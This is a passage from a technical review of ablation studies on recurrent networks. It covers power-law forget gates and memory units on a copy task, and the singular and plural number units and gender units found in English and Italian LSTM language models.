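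Suppose a unit has $p = 0.3$. At a reset its forget gate is $0.001^{0.3}$, or about 0.13, so it drops most of its old content and writes something new. One step later the gate is at 0.81, after ten steps at 0.97 and after 200 steps at 0.9985. The longer the value has been there, the more slowly it decays. Leaving out the tiny $\varepsilon$, the product of all these gate values simplifies, because each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

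$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^p \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^p \cdots \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^p = (n+1)^{-p}$$

After 200 steps this leaves $201^{-0.3}$, or 20 percent. The table compares it with two ordinary forget gates that stay constant.

| Steps since the reset | Power law, $p = 0.3$ | Constant gate, $f = 0.97$ | Constant gate, $f = 0.992$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 74% | 92% |
| 50 | 31% | 22% | 67% |
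| 200 | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 500 | 15% | practically nothing | 2% |
| 1,000 | 13% | practically nothing | 0.03% |

An ordinary gate can retain as much as the power law after 200 steps, and more before that, but only if its value is 0.992. At 0.97, it loses nearly everything by then. The power law's exponent needs much less precision, since even $p = 0.5$ leaves 7 percent after 200 steps.

At a delay of 200, the pLSTM learned the copy task faster than the plain LSTM and the chrono network. At 500, the plain LSTM failed to learn the task, and the pLSTM learned it faster than the chrono network. At 1,000, the pLSTM and the chrono network learned at a similar rate. When Chien and colleagues fixed the exponent at the same value for all units, networks with smaller exponents learned faster, and those with an exponent of 1 or more still had trouble after 1,000 passes through the training data.

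### The units that wait

To find out where the trained pLSTM kept the sequence, Chien and colleagues plotted the reference time of every unit during the task. For most units it closely followed the current step, which means they were resetting all the time. About 25 units at a delay of 200, and about 20 at a delay of 500, kept an old reference time at least until the network began to reproduce the symbols. Chien and colleagues call these "later-reset units" but give no numerical threshold for a late reset, so the selection depends on reading a plot.

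These late-resetting units had smaller exponents than most others, and they adapted to the delay. When the researchers trained a pLSTM on delays that varied from sequence to sequence, it used the same units each time, and those units didn't reset until the signal arrived.

The network's average exponent was 0.41 at a delay of 200 and 0.19 at 500, which fits the need for slower decay over longer delays. The paper reports a t-statistic of 6.9 and a difference of 0.87 standard deviations for this comparison. These two numbers are consistent if the researchers compared the 128 units of one network with the 128 units of another, because $0.87 \times \sqrt{128/2}$ is about 7. In that case there is only one network per delay, and some of the difference could come from chance variation in training.

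Late resetting shows that a unit is slow, but not what it holds. A sequence of ten symbols, each drawn from a set of eight, contains 30 bits. If each late-resetting unit only distinguished high from low, 25 units could hold 25 bits and 20 units could hold 20. The networks reached over 99 percent accuracy, which suggests that either some of these units distinguish more than two values or other units hold part of the sequence.

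### The ablation curves

Chien and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the 128 units and silenced them in batches of five, keeping earlier batches silenced and tracking accuracy throughout. At a delay of 200, accuracy fell more slowly in the pLSTM than in the plain LSTM, and fastest in the chrono network. When they silenced the pLSTM's late-resetting units first, its accuracy fell faster than when they silenced units at random.

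The paper shows the curves only as a plot and states no accuracies in the text, so it gives no figure for how much the first 25 targeted removals reduced accuracy. It also doesn't report how many trained networks or random orders the curves represent, or how units were silenced, which could mean setting a unit's activation to zero or blocking its cell. It does specify five networks of each type for a separate test with unfamiliar delays.

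The evidence at a delay of 500 is weaker still. Chien and colleagues state that the pLSTM was more robust there too, but the figure they refer to has a caption about a different task. The plain LSTM also never learned to copy at that delay, so it had little accuracy to lose.

"Ablating the Long-Range Memory Units of Recurrent Networks" selects the late-resetting units by their reference times rather than by the damage from silencing them, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of picking units that happened to look important.

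### Does robustness imply a sparse code?

Chien and colleagues attribute the pLSTM's robustness to a sparse code. If only a few units hold the sequence, random removal mostly hits units that don't matter. On this view, the chrono network is fragile because it spreads the sequence over many units. That is plausible because its initialization gives it many slow units from the start.

However, a slow fall in accuracy can suggest the opposite. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced more and more units in image classifiers, following ten random orders. Classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than classifiers trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues took the fast fall as a sign of heavy reliance on individual units or combinations of units. By that standard,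 the robust pLSTM would rely on them least.

The conflict disappears once we separate the number of units a network uses from how much its accuracy depends on each one. When units are removed at random, accuracy falls slowly if the network uses few units, but also if it uses many and holds spare copies of the information. Targeted removal can distinguish these cases, because if spare copies are spread evenly over the network, it shouldn't matter which units are removed first. In the pLSTM it did matter, which is stronger evidence than the random-removal result. This outcome wasn't guaranteed, since Morcos and colleagues found that units with a strong preference for one class of image were often no more important than others.

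The sparse code doesn't fully explain the robustness, because the 25 late-resetting units thought to hold the memory make up almost a fifth of the network's 128 units. A random batch of five contains one of them on average, and ten random removals have a 90 percent chance of including at least one. If accuracy stays high anyway, the small group must have enough redundancy to lose a few units with little loss of accuracy.

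The published experiment would allow a sharper test of whether the other 103 units matter. If they contributed nothing, silencing 25 random units should do about as much damage as silencing the first targeted batch of five, because about five of the 25 would be late-resetting. The random curve should then look like the targeted curve stretched about fivefold. If it falls faster than that, the other units matter too. Chien and colleagues don't make this comparison and draw their conclusion only from the order of the curves.

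### Differences between the networks

The comparison between architectures is also uncertain because the three networks may have given the correct symbol different probabilities before the ablation. A network that gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it only 0.40, with the remainder spread over the seven wrong symbols, can both score 100 percent, but the same disturbance may cause errors only in the second. The pLSTM learned the task soonest, so if all three networks trained for equally long, it had the most time to raise the correct symbol's probability further. Training the networks to the same loss, and plotting loss as well as accuracy during the ablation, would show how much this matters. This difference can't explain why targeted removal did more harm than random removal in the pLSTM, though, because both curves come from the same kind of network on the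 same task.

The power-law gate may also protect the surviving units. In an LSTM with ordinary gates, silencing some units can shorten the memory of the others by shifting their forget gates. For a unit with a timescale of 200 steps, if the ablation lowers the total input to the forget gate by 1, the share of a stored value that remains after 210 steps drops from 35 to 6 percent.

In a pLSTM, the decay depends on the exponent, which is fixed after training, and on the time since the last reset. Silenced units can affect the decay only through the reset gate. If the input to that gate is −8, a shift of 1 towards resetting hardly matters, and a unit with $p = 0.3$ still retains about 20 percent. The pLSTM might therefore tolerate random removal better than the others even if it stored the sequence in just as many units. Researchers could check this by recording all gate values in the intact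 network and imposing them during the ablation. Any advantage the pLSTM then lost would have come from its gates, not from a sparse code.

### Storage, activity or recall?

Silencing the late-resetting units could also do more damage because they are more active. Slow units are often more active because small contributions build up in them, but that doesn't happen here. A pLSTM unit adds only as much as it discards, so its stored value is a weighted average of its candidate values, and slowness alone doesn't push that average away from zero. Late-resetting units may still have larger candidate values, more open output gates or stronger outgoing weights.

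*Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) suggests a simple control. It ranks units in image classifiers by total activity and removes them in order, once starting with the most active and once with the least active. For the pLSTM, researchers could silence the 25 most active units that reset constantly. If this did as much harm as silencing the late-resetting units, activity would be the more likely explanation.

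Alternatively, silencing these units might damage recall but leave storage intact. During recall, the network receives only dummy inputs, so it has to keep track of which symbol comes next. A unit that did this would be essential for recalling all ten symbols, even if it stored none of them.

An LSTM can develop units of this general kind. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained a 100-unit LSTM on English text to name the middle word of a 300-word sequence. One unit's activation rose steadily until the middle word arrived, then dropped to almost zero. This activation accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the number of steps elapsed. Liu and colleagues didn't silence the unit, but silencing it might well ruin the network's recall even though the unit only counts steps.

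Copy networks trained on a delay of 200 steps still performed above chance at other delays, so they probably don't count out the delay. Chien and colleagues infer that the plain LSTM and the pLSTM respond to the signal instead. But a unit that registers the signal would also change its behaviour when recall starts, and the researchers identified late-resetting units by that change.

The network's mistakes after a unit is silenced would help show what that unit did. If the unit stored the third symbol, mainly the third output should be wrong. If it tracked the position, correct symbols should appear in the wrong places, and if it registered the signal to start copying, the network might keep producing dummy symbols. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found something similar in image classifiers,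 where most units contributed mainly to a few classes of image, so overall accuracy understated each unit's effect.

A more direct test would be to replace the stored values of the late-resetting units just once, halfway through a delay of 200 steps, with their averages over many sequences at that step. With $p = 0.3$, the input gate is about 0.003 by then, so the units could hardly store anything new before the signal. Their reset gates would still work, and they could play their normal part in recall. A collapse in accuracy would suggest that the units store the sequence.

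### Swapping the contents

Units that reset at every step can still preserve information together, so even a collapse in performance after such a replacement wouldn't show that the late-resetting units hold the whole sequence. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a solution to a similar copying task in which every stored item moves to a different part of the hidden state at each step without being lost. The other 103 units of the pLSTM could in principle do this, because their candidate values depend on the previous hidden state.

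To settle whether the late-resetting units hold the whole sequence, researchers could run the network on sequences A and B, stop both runs during the delay, and move those units' stored values and reference times from run B into run A. If those units hold all of it, the network should then output B. If other units hold part of the sequence, it should output a mixture of A and B, or something unrelated to either.

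Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this kind of experiment with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Their networks had to repeat up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, without a delay. In networks with 1,024 units, different groups of units closed their gates at different moments, and each group stored the symbol from one position in the sequence. Exchanging the part of the state that stored a position's symbol changed the output as intended every time.

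In networks with 64 units, exchanging the part for a single position never worked. The gates closed gradually and together, so the same units held all the symbols, each at a different scale. The researchers could still replace a chosen symbol with 87 percent accuracy by subtracting it at the scale of its position and adding another. At 128 units, the size of the pLSTM, exchanging the part for a single position worked only 1 percent of the time, while the method based on scale reached 89 percent. If the pLSTM's 25 late-resetting units also store symbols at different scales, each unit may hold some information about all ten symbols, and silencing one would degrade the whole sequence instead of deleting a symbol.

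## Two units that carry grammatical number in an English language model

Choosing between "greets" and "greet" takes much less memory than copying ten random symbols. A language model only needs to remember one bit, whether the subject was singular or plural. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues looked for the units that store this bit by silencing each unit of an LSTM in turn. Silencing one unit reduced the network's accuracy to near chance on certain sentences with singular subjects, and silencing another did the same for the corresponding sentences with plural subjects.

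### The agreement task

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. A noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number is called an attractor, because people sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned this into a test in which a neural network reads the sentence up to the verb and must predict whether the verb is singular or plural.

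Ordinary sentences make this test too easy because the subject is usually the last noun before the verb. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that received only the common nouns of each Wikipedia sentence, and it still got about 96 percent of the verbs right. When four attractors came before the verb, networks of this kind were wrong up to 84 percent of the time. Attractors therefore help distinguish a network that remembers the subject's number from one that uses the number of the last noun.

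The same study found units that seemed to remember grammatical number. In an LSTM with 50 units, trained specifically to predict the verb's number, one unit kept the main subject's number throughout a long phrase, while another followed the most recent noun. But Linzen and colleagues only plotted these units' activity, so they couldn't tell whether the network relied on them.

### The network and the test sentences

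Lakretz and colleagues used a network that Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of English Wikipedia text for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). It has two layers of 650 units each and a 50,000-word vocabulary, and its training included no instruction about agreement. The best five English networks of this type chose the right verb form 74 percent of the time even in grammatical nonsense sentences, where word meanings don't help.

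Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences from fixed patterns, using small pools of words such as 20 nouns for subjects and objects and 15 verbs. For each pattern, they used singular and plural versions of the subject and of any noun after it, with 600 sentences for each combination. "The boy near the cars greets" has a singular subject and a plural attractor, while "the boy near the car greets" has no attractor, because both nouns are singular. The network is correct on a sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

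### Silencing every unit in turn

The researchers zeroed 1,300 units one at a time. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, had by far the largest effects. The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means a fall of less than 10 percent, for which the paper gives no exact figure.

| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 988 | Without 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
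| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | 82 | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | – | 79.2 |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | 54.0 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | – | 63.7 |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |

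Removing unit 988 greatly reduces accuracy only for singular subjects, and removing unit 776 does so only for plural ones. A general disturbance to the network would not easily explain this pattern, because removing 988 should then also reduce accuracy on "the boys near the car", which is about as difficult for the intact network as "the boy near the cars". The same argument applies to 776, with singular and plural swapped.

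The table also separates the effect of distance from that of interference. "Openly and deliberately" and "near the cars" both put three words between subject and verb. Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy by about 17 points when the adverbs intervene and by 33 when the phrase containing the attractor does. So distance alone lowers accuracy, and an attractor roughly doubles the drop.

Because the researchers picked these units for how much ablating them lowered accuracy, chance could have exaggerated the effect. With 600 sentences, the sampling error of an accuracy figure is at most about 2 percentage points. If ablating each of 1,300 units had no real effect, the largest apparent drop would typically be 6 or 7 points. The observed drops of 33 and 44 points are far larger.

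The intact network has more trouble carrying singular subjects across an attractor, and the reason is less clear. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it falls back on the more common verb form, which is the plural because forms like "greet" also serve as the infinitive. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) reports contrary evidence that a language model's weights treat the singular as the default. The ablation results are inconclusive. After "near the car", accuracy is lower with the plural unit removed than with the singular unit removed, but adding "kindly" reverses this.

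### Why a mixed test set missed the singular unit

Lakretz and colleagues repeated the ablations on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy fell from 93.9 to 75.3 percent without unit 776, the plural unit, but by less than 10 percent without unit 988, the singular unit. A researcher who used only these natural sentences would have found the plural unit and overlooked the singular one. Lakretz and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of sentence types in the set.

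The mixture can be reconstructed roughly. Gulordava and colleagues selected 2,000 sentences each with zero, one and two attractors, and kept all the available ones with three (1,329) or four (347). The attractors of a singular subject are plural nouns, which are rarer than singular ones. In Linzen and colleagues' corpus, 68 percent of subjects were singular. If every noun were singular with that probability, independently of the others, then among sentences with $n$ attractors the ratio of plural to singular subjects would be

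$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.68^n}{0.68 \times 0.32^n} = 2.125^{\,n-1}$$

Singular and plural subjects are equally common in sentences with one attractor, but with four attractors there are nearly ten plural subjects for every singular one. Of all the sentences in the set, about 49 percent would then have at least one attractor and a plural subject, and 25 percent at least one attractor and a singular one.

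If removing a unit lowered accuracy on these sentences as much as it did on "the boys near the car" and "the boy near the cars", average accuracy would fall by about 22 points without unit 776 and by 8 without unit 988. The measured fall for unit 776 was 18.6 points, and a fall of 8 would be too small for the paper to report. This estimate is rough because nouns in real sentences aren't independent, but it shows that the choice of sentences could make unit 988 look unimportant even if the network relies on it heavily.

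### Write, protect, release

The accuracy figures show that the network needs these two units, but not what they do. To find out, Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and stored values of both units at each word. In "the boy near the cars greets", unit 988 works as follows:

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes, which clears the old content, and the input gate opens, which writes a negative value into the cell.
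2. During "near the cars", the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the value survives and "cars" can't replace it.
3. At "cars", the output gate opens, because the network has to predict the verb as soon as it has read the word before it.

When the subject is plural, the input gate of 988 stays shut, and 776 stores a negative value instead.

A negative value can favour the singular verb because the unit's outgoing weights to singular verb forms are also negative. If the cell holds −1.2 and the output gate is at 0.9, the activation is $0.9 \times \tanh(-1.2)$, or about −0.75. With a weight of −1 to "greets" and +1 to "greet", the unit adds 0.75 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.75 from that of "greet". If the two forms were otherwise equally likely, this would raise "greets" from 50 to 82 percent of their combined probability, and silencing the unit would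 return it to 50 percent.

Unlike in the ideal scheme, the input gate is lower but not yet shut at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number. The partly open gate may also explain why the stored value drops below −1 before the verb. Both the input gate and the size of the candidate value are limited to 1, so a single write into an empty cell can't take the value below −1, but two writes in a row can.

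The gate recordings also weaken the usual objection to zeroing, which is that it sets a unit to a value it rarely takes, because unit 988 should stay near zero whenever the subject is plural. It may still be unusual for both number units to be near zero at once between a subject and its verb.

Here "long-range" refers to subjects and verbs at most four words apart, whereas the copy task required memory over hundreds of steps. Even a forget gate of 0.8 would keep about half of a stored value over three words. These units are special because their input gates block the attractor. Lakretz and colleagues chose them without measuring their timescales, though later work has done so.

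### The unit that controls the gates

To preserve the subject's number, the gates have to respond to the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track syntax, without using verb number or ablation. They labelled each word with its syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at that point, and trained a regression to predict the depth from the activations of all units. They chose the words so that position in the sentence didn't predict depth. On new data, the regression explained 85 percent of the variation in depth.

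Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in this regression. Its stored value rises between the subject and its verb and drops abruptly after the verb. The pattern holds across adverbs, prepositional phrases, and even relative clauses with their own verbs.

The researchers then scaled each recurrent weight by the sending unit's maximum activity and compared the weights from unit 1150 to the two number units' gates with all the other recurrent weights to those gates. The weights to the forget gates of 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and those to the input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it does the opposite, and the number units can store a new subject's number.

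Suppose that without 1150, the inputs to a number unit's forget gate add up to 1 and those to its input gate add up to 0. The gates would then be at 0.73 and 0.5. Only 39 percent of the stored value would remain after three words, and the attractor would enter the cell at half strength. If 1150 adds 4 to the first sum and subtracts 4 from the second, the gates move to 0.993 and 0.018. Then 98 percent of the value remains after three words, and the attractor adds almost nothing to the cell.

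This is good evidence for the ablation result because it comes from a different source. The regression identified unit 1150 without using information about which units cause damage when silenced, and the trained network's weights don't depend on the choice of replacement value. Yet this syntax unit has some of the strongest connections into the gates of the two units found by ablation, 776 and 988. The outgoing weights of 776 and 988, unlike those of two arbitrary units, also separate singular from plural verb forms, as they should if these units store grammatical number.

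However, unit 1150 isn't critical in the same way. The search tested all 1,300 units, and only silencing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance in the hardest sentences. If 1150 alone controlled the gates, silencing it should have had a similar effect for both singular and plural subjects. Other inputs probably keep the gates working well enough without it, which would mean that this memory has a backup for its control but not for its storage.

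Lakretz and colleagues also silenced 1150 together with the other units that had unusually large weights in the regression, and compared the damage with that from 1,000 random sets of the same size:

| Test sentences | p-value |
|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | below 0.001 |
| the boys near the car | 0.052 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 0.011 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.024 |

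The paper calls the p-value of 0.052 marginally significant. With five tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons (Holm's method) would leave only the two results for singular subjects below 0.05. The syntax units as a group therefore matter for agreement, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the two number units, and the paper doesn't report how far accuracy fell.

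The two number units also act on each other. The weights between them are positive, and both units are negative when they store a number, so each tends to close the other's gates. Silencing 776, the plural unit, removes this inhibition from 988, which might then store something it normally wouldn't. That could help explain an unexpected result in the first table, where silencing 776 lowers accuracy by 20 points on "the boys near the cars", even though the noun next to the verb is also plural. If so, part of the drop comes from the change in 988 rather than from losing the number that 776 stored. Comparing the effect of silencing both units with that of silencing 776 alone would test this.

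### What the rest of the network knows

Removing either unit does no visible harm when the verb directly follows the subject, so some other part of the network must also represent number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the subject's number from the stored values of all units except 776 and 988 when the network reads the subject. They then applied it at every later word in sentences with an attractor and scored it from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always wrong.

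The score stayed fairly high up to the "the" before the attractor, then fell to 0 around the attractor. A score of 0 means that number was still encoded in the same form but was now the attractor's number, since the score would have been 0.5 if the information had disappeared. A classifier using only unit 776 or only unit 988 kept a high score throughout.

Linzen and Baroni (2020) stress in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* that a network may not use the information a classifier can read from it. Lakretz and colleagues therefore identified ten more second-layer units whose outgoing weights separate singular from plural verbs and whose stored values change to match the number of the latest noun. Silencing these ten short-range number units reduced accuracy on the easier patterns more than silencing random sets of ten did, with $p < 0.01$ on each pattern. Silencing them together with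 units 776 and 988 gave the same result against random sets of twelve.

All ten short-range units are in the second layer, and the researchers selected them for their connections to verbs, but the paper doesn't report matching the random units by layer or outgoing weight. A stricter control would use second-layer units whose weights to verbs are equally strong but don't separate singular from plural.

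Even so, the comparison shows a weakness of silencing units one at a time. Removing any one unit didn't harm the easy patterns, but removing ten together did, so several units must hold the same information. The exhaustive search rules out any other single unit as important as 776 or 988, but it can't rule out a pair in which each unit makes up for the loss of the other, and the 1,300 units form 844,350 possible pairs.

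The short-range units also explain most of the first table. In "the boy near the car", they switch from tracking "boy" to tracking "car", but both nouns are singular, so the verb still comes out right without 988. In "the boy near the cars", they push the prediction towards the plural, and nothing as strong as 988 remains to counteract them. If they alone determined the verb, accuracy without 988 would fall towards zero, but it falls only to 54 percent. Either some trace of the subject's number survives elsewhere, or the network's bias towards particular verb forms happens to produce the right answer about half the time. The influence of the wrong noun is easier to see in "the boys near Pat", where accuracy drops to 39.9 percent without 776.

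Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two number units almost always favoured the correct form, even in sentences where the network as a whole chose the wrong one. They suggested that the short-range units may have outweighed the number units, but left this for later work.

### How far the result reaches

These experiments establish that one network relies on two units to carry grammatical number past an attractor in a few simple sentence patterns. They don't show how it remembers the topic of a paragraph or the name of a person, which may involve many more units. The patterns also contain only one subject and verb at a time. Linzen and Baroni point out that such a small store can't track two subjects at once. In "the kid that the parents of our neighbour like is tall", the store is already holding the number of "kid", so the network has to choose "like" with the help of short-range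 units that have just switched to the number of "neighbour".

A footnote in the 2019 paper reports that the main findings held in networks with other random starting weights and settings, but gives no numbers. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports similar small sets of units in Italian networks. *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) reports them in eight French networks, where between one and five units were critical for grammatical gender.

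Transformers seem to depend much less on single units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) silenced the 1 percent of units that responded most to a given grammatical rule, at least 675 units per model. Accuracy fell by an average of only 7.6 percent, while silencing random units lowered it by 1.7 percent.

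## Twenty Italian language models and the number of units that must be removed

The two English number units came from a single published network, so they might have been an accident of its random starting weights. To check, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search in 20 Italian networks in *Exploring Processing of Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), published in *Cognition* in 2021 as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. One network was an Italian LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues, built like their English one. The researchers trained the other 19 on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia text with the same settings, changing only the random initialization.

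The researchers chose Italian partly to avoid an imbalance in English, where plural verb forms are far more common than singular ones. Italian adjectives also agree with their nouns in gender, which provided a second feature to test.

### Removing units in order of their effect

The researchers first set each unit's activation to zero in turn and measured accuracy on sentences such as "the boys next to the farmer know". In the published network, unit 815 in the second layer had the largest effect. Without it, accuracy fell from 94 to 75 percent for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98 to 95 percent for singular subjects with a plural attractor.

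They expressed each effect as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the average effect of all 1,300 units. The table lists every unit they report as significant. The losses for units other than 815 are estimates calculated from the z-scores.

| Unit | Plural subject: z-score | Points lost | Singular subject: z-score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 815 | −27.1 | 19 | −30.1 | 3 |
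| 860 | −18.0 | about 13 | – | – |
| 1119 | −7.9 | about 6 | −6.8 | less than 1 |
| 782 | −7.4 | about 5 | – | – |

The loss of 3 points has a more extreme z-score than the loss of 19 because almost no other unit affects singular subjects. A z-score measures how unusual a unit's effect is, not how much removing the unit hurts the network's accuracy. The z-scores do show how concentrated the effects are. The squares of all 1,300 z-scores must add up to 1,300, and for plural subjects the squares for the four listed units add up to 1,176, so those four units account for about 90 percent of the variation.

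In each of the 20 networks, at least one unit had a z-score below −17.3, but removing a single unit never reduced accuracy to chance. The English network, where removing one unit was enough, looks like an extreme case. Lakretz and colleagues therefore removed several units together. They ranked all 1,300 units by the effect of removing each one alone, then removed the first, the first two, and so on up to the first ten. They call this a top-k ablation.

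For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance when two units, or 0.15 percent of the network, were removed, and every network reached chance with fewer than four removed. Removing the units together seems to have a slightly larger effect than the sum of removing each one separately. If the losses in the table simply added up, removing units 815, 860 and 1119 would leave the published network at about 57 percent accuracy, still above chance.

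### Accuracy below chance

Removing more units lowered average accuracy on these sentences to about 10 percent, below the roughly 50 percent expected if the networks had lost the subject's number and were guessing. They chose the singular verb most of the time, so Lakretz and colleagues conclude that all 20 defaulted to the singular.

The singular attractor could also have produced these errors, since the short-range units follow the latest noun. If so, a plural attractor should mislead the network just as badly after a singular subject, but accuracy on singular subjects stayed higher in all 20 networks. Sentences with two plural nouns would separate the explanations more clearly, because only a network that falls back on the singular would get them wrong.

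A default to the singular changes the accuracy that counts as chance. If a network with no information about the subject picks the singular 90 percent of the time, it scores 90 percent on singular subjects and 10 percent on plural ones. A score of 50 percent on plural subjects is then only about halfway from perfect accuracy to chance, and the network must still retain the subject's number in roughly 44 percent of those sentences to reach it. The two units whose removal brings the average to 50 percent therefore do not hold all the information about number. High accuracy on singular subjects is also weak evidence of memory, because the default alone could produce it.

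A network that defaults to the singular can store only plurals, and many of these networks seem to do so. In 19 of the 20, the top-ranked unit had the gate pattern seen in English, writing to its cell at the subject and blocking the attractor. Seven of those units, including unit 815, stored a negative value for one number and a positive value for the other. The rest used a one-sided code, and in the plotted examples the cell stores a value only for plural subjects.

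The default number in Gulordava and colleagues' English network is still unclear. *Analysing Neural Language Models* argues that it is the singular. It split each activation into the part that came from a chosen word and the rest, and found that the score of a plural verb depended strongly on the subject, while that of a singular verb did not. But in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) counted the same network's errors on nested sentences. The network again did worse on singular subjects, which suggests that the default is the plural. Lakretz and colleagues propose that networks favour the verb form without a special ending, which is the plural in English and the singular in Italian. That would explain the difference between the languages, but not why the two methods disagree about the English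 network.

### Gender

For gender, the researchers used sentences such as "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), where the adjective must match "bambino" and not "madre". Removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy. After three removals, it was 56 percent for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52 percent for the reverse. In the published network, the most important unit was 1100, which holds the subject's gender until the adjective and has no special role in number agreement.

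Accuracy didn't fall below chance here, and the networks showed no default gender. This result is the easier one to interpret, because a network without the information should score 50 percent. The paper reports the average accuracy as 56 ± 4 percent. If the 4 is a standard error over 20 networks, as in the accompanying plot, the standard deviation between networks is about 18 points, so some of them probably remained well above chance.

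### The missing random sets

The z-scores compare each unit with every other unit, which is a complete control for removing one unit. For removing two or more, Lakretz and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of the same size. In the published network, the effects of removing single units other than the four in the table have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on plural subjects. A random pair has a 0.6 percent chance of including any of those four. So unless other units do far more harm together than individually, removing a random pair would almost never come close to the damage from removing the top two.

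The gap matters more when ten units are removed. Any damage might make a network revert to its default, and accuracy on plural subjects would then fall below chance even if the later units in the ranking stored nothing about grammatical number. Removing ten random units, or the top two plus random others, would show whether this happens.

The researchers also ranked and tested the units on the same agreement task and report no separate set of sentences for the test. Noise can't explain a loss of 19 points when other units vary by 0.2, but it could easily affect which units rank fifth to tenth, since only four stood out in the published network. Newly generated sentences would be a weak check anyway, because they would use the same 20 nouns and 16 verbs.

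Two other measurements support the top of the ranking without relying on ablation. The researchers multiplied each unit's outgoing weights to the verbs by its average activity just before the verb. In the published network, only the first four units clearly separated singular from plural forms, and across all 20 networks these products were smaller for lower-ranked units. Recordings showed that the first unit held the subject's number reliably, the second held it less reliably, and the third didn't hold it over a long stretch. So three removals may be enough to break the memory even though fewer than three units store it.

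### Units that matter only together

As in English, the search can't detect two units that make up for each other's loss. Both would rank somewhere in the middle of the 1,300, so a top-k ablation that stops at ten would never remove them together.

Each count is therefore an upper bound on the smallest number of units whose removal breaks the memory. If a network reaches chance after three removals, removing some other pair might have had the same effect. The counts also don't measure how many units carry the information, because any number of units further down the list could hold spare copies of it.

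Researchers could improve the search by ranking the remaining units again after each removal. A backup unit that takes over once unit 815 is gone would then move to the top of the ranking. Ten rounds of this require 12,955 tests instead of 1,300, which is feasible for networks of this size. The search would still miss a pair of units if removing either one alone does no harm but removing both does.

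### Two subjects at once

Linzen and Baroni argue that such a small store can't track two subjects at once, which can be tested. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) add in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* that a larger network wouldn't help, because networks of different sizes all developed similarly few long-range units.

The prediction applies only when the network must remember both subjects at once and other nouns separate both from their verbs. If the inner subject comes directly before its verb, the network can use its short-range units. Lakretz and colleagues tested four constructions with 4,096 sentences each. The table shows the published network's results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differed in number.

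| English equivalent | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The boy says that the women **know** the dog | good | almost no errors |
| The boy says that the women next to the son **know** the dog | good | almost no errors |
| The boy who the daughters **love** knows the farmer | none | many errors, but better than chance |
| The boy who the daughters near the woman **love** knows the farmer | poor | worse than chance |

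In both nested constructions, the network handled the outer verb ("knows") better than chance. The activity of unit 815 was consistent with this. In the first two constructions, it returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of "women". In the last two, it held the number of "boy" through the inner clause.

This result adds evidence that ablation can't provide, because it comes from intact networks, where no replacement value could have caused it, and from constructions that weren't used to choose the units. It also counts against the alternative explanation that networks find longer distances harder, since the network fails on "love", which is closer to its subject than "knows" is. If the prediction had failed and the networks had handled two distant subjects, the top-k result would have looked as if it only showed that a few units were fragile, while the information was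 stored elsewhere.

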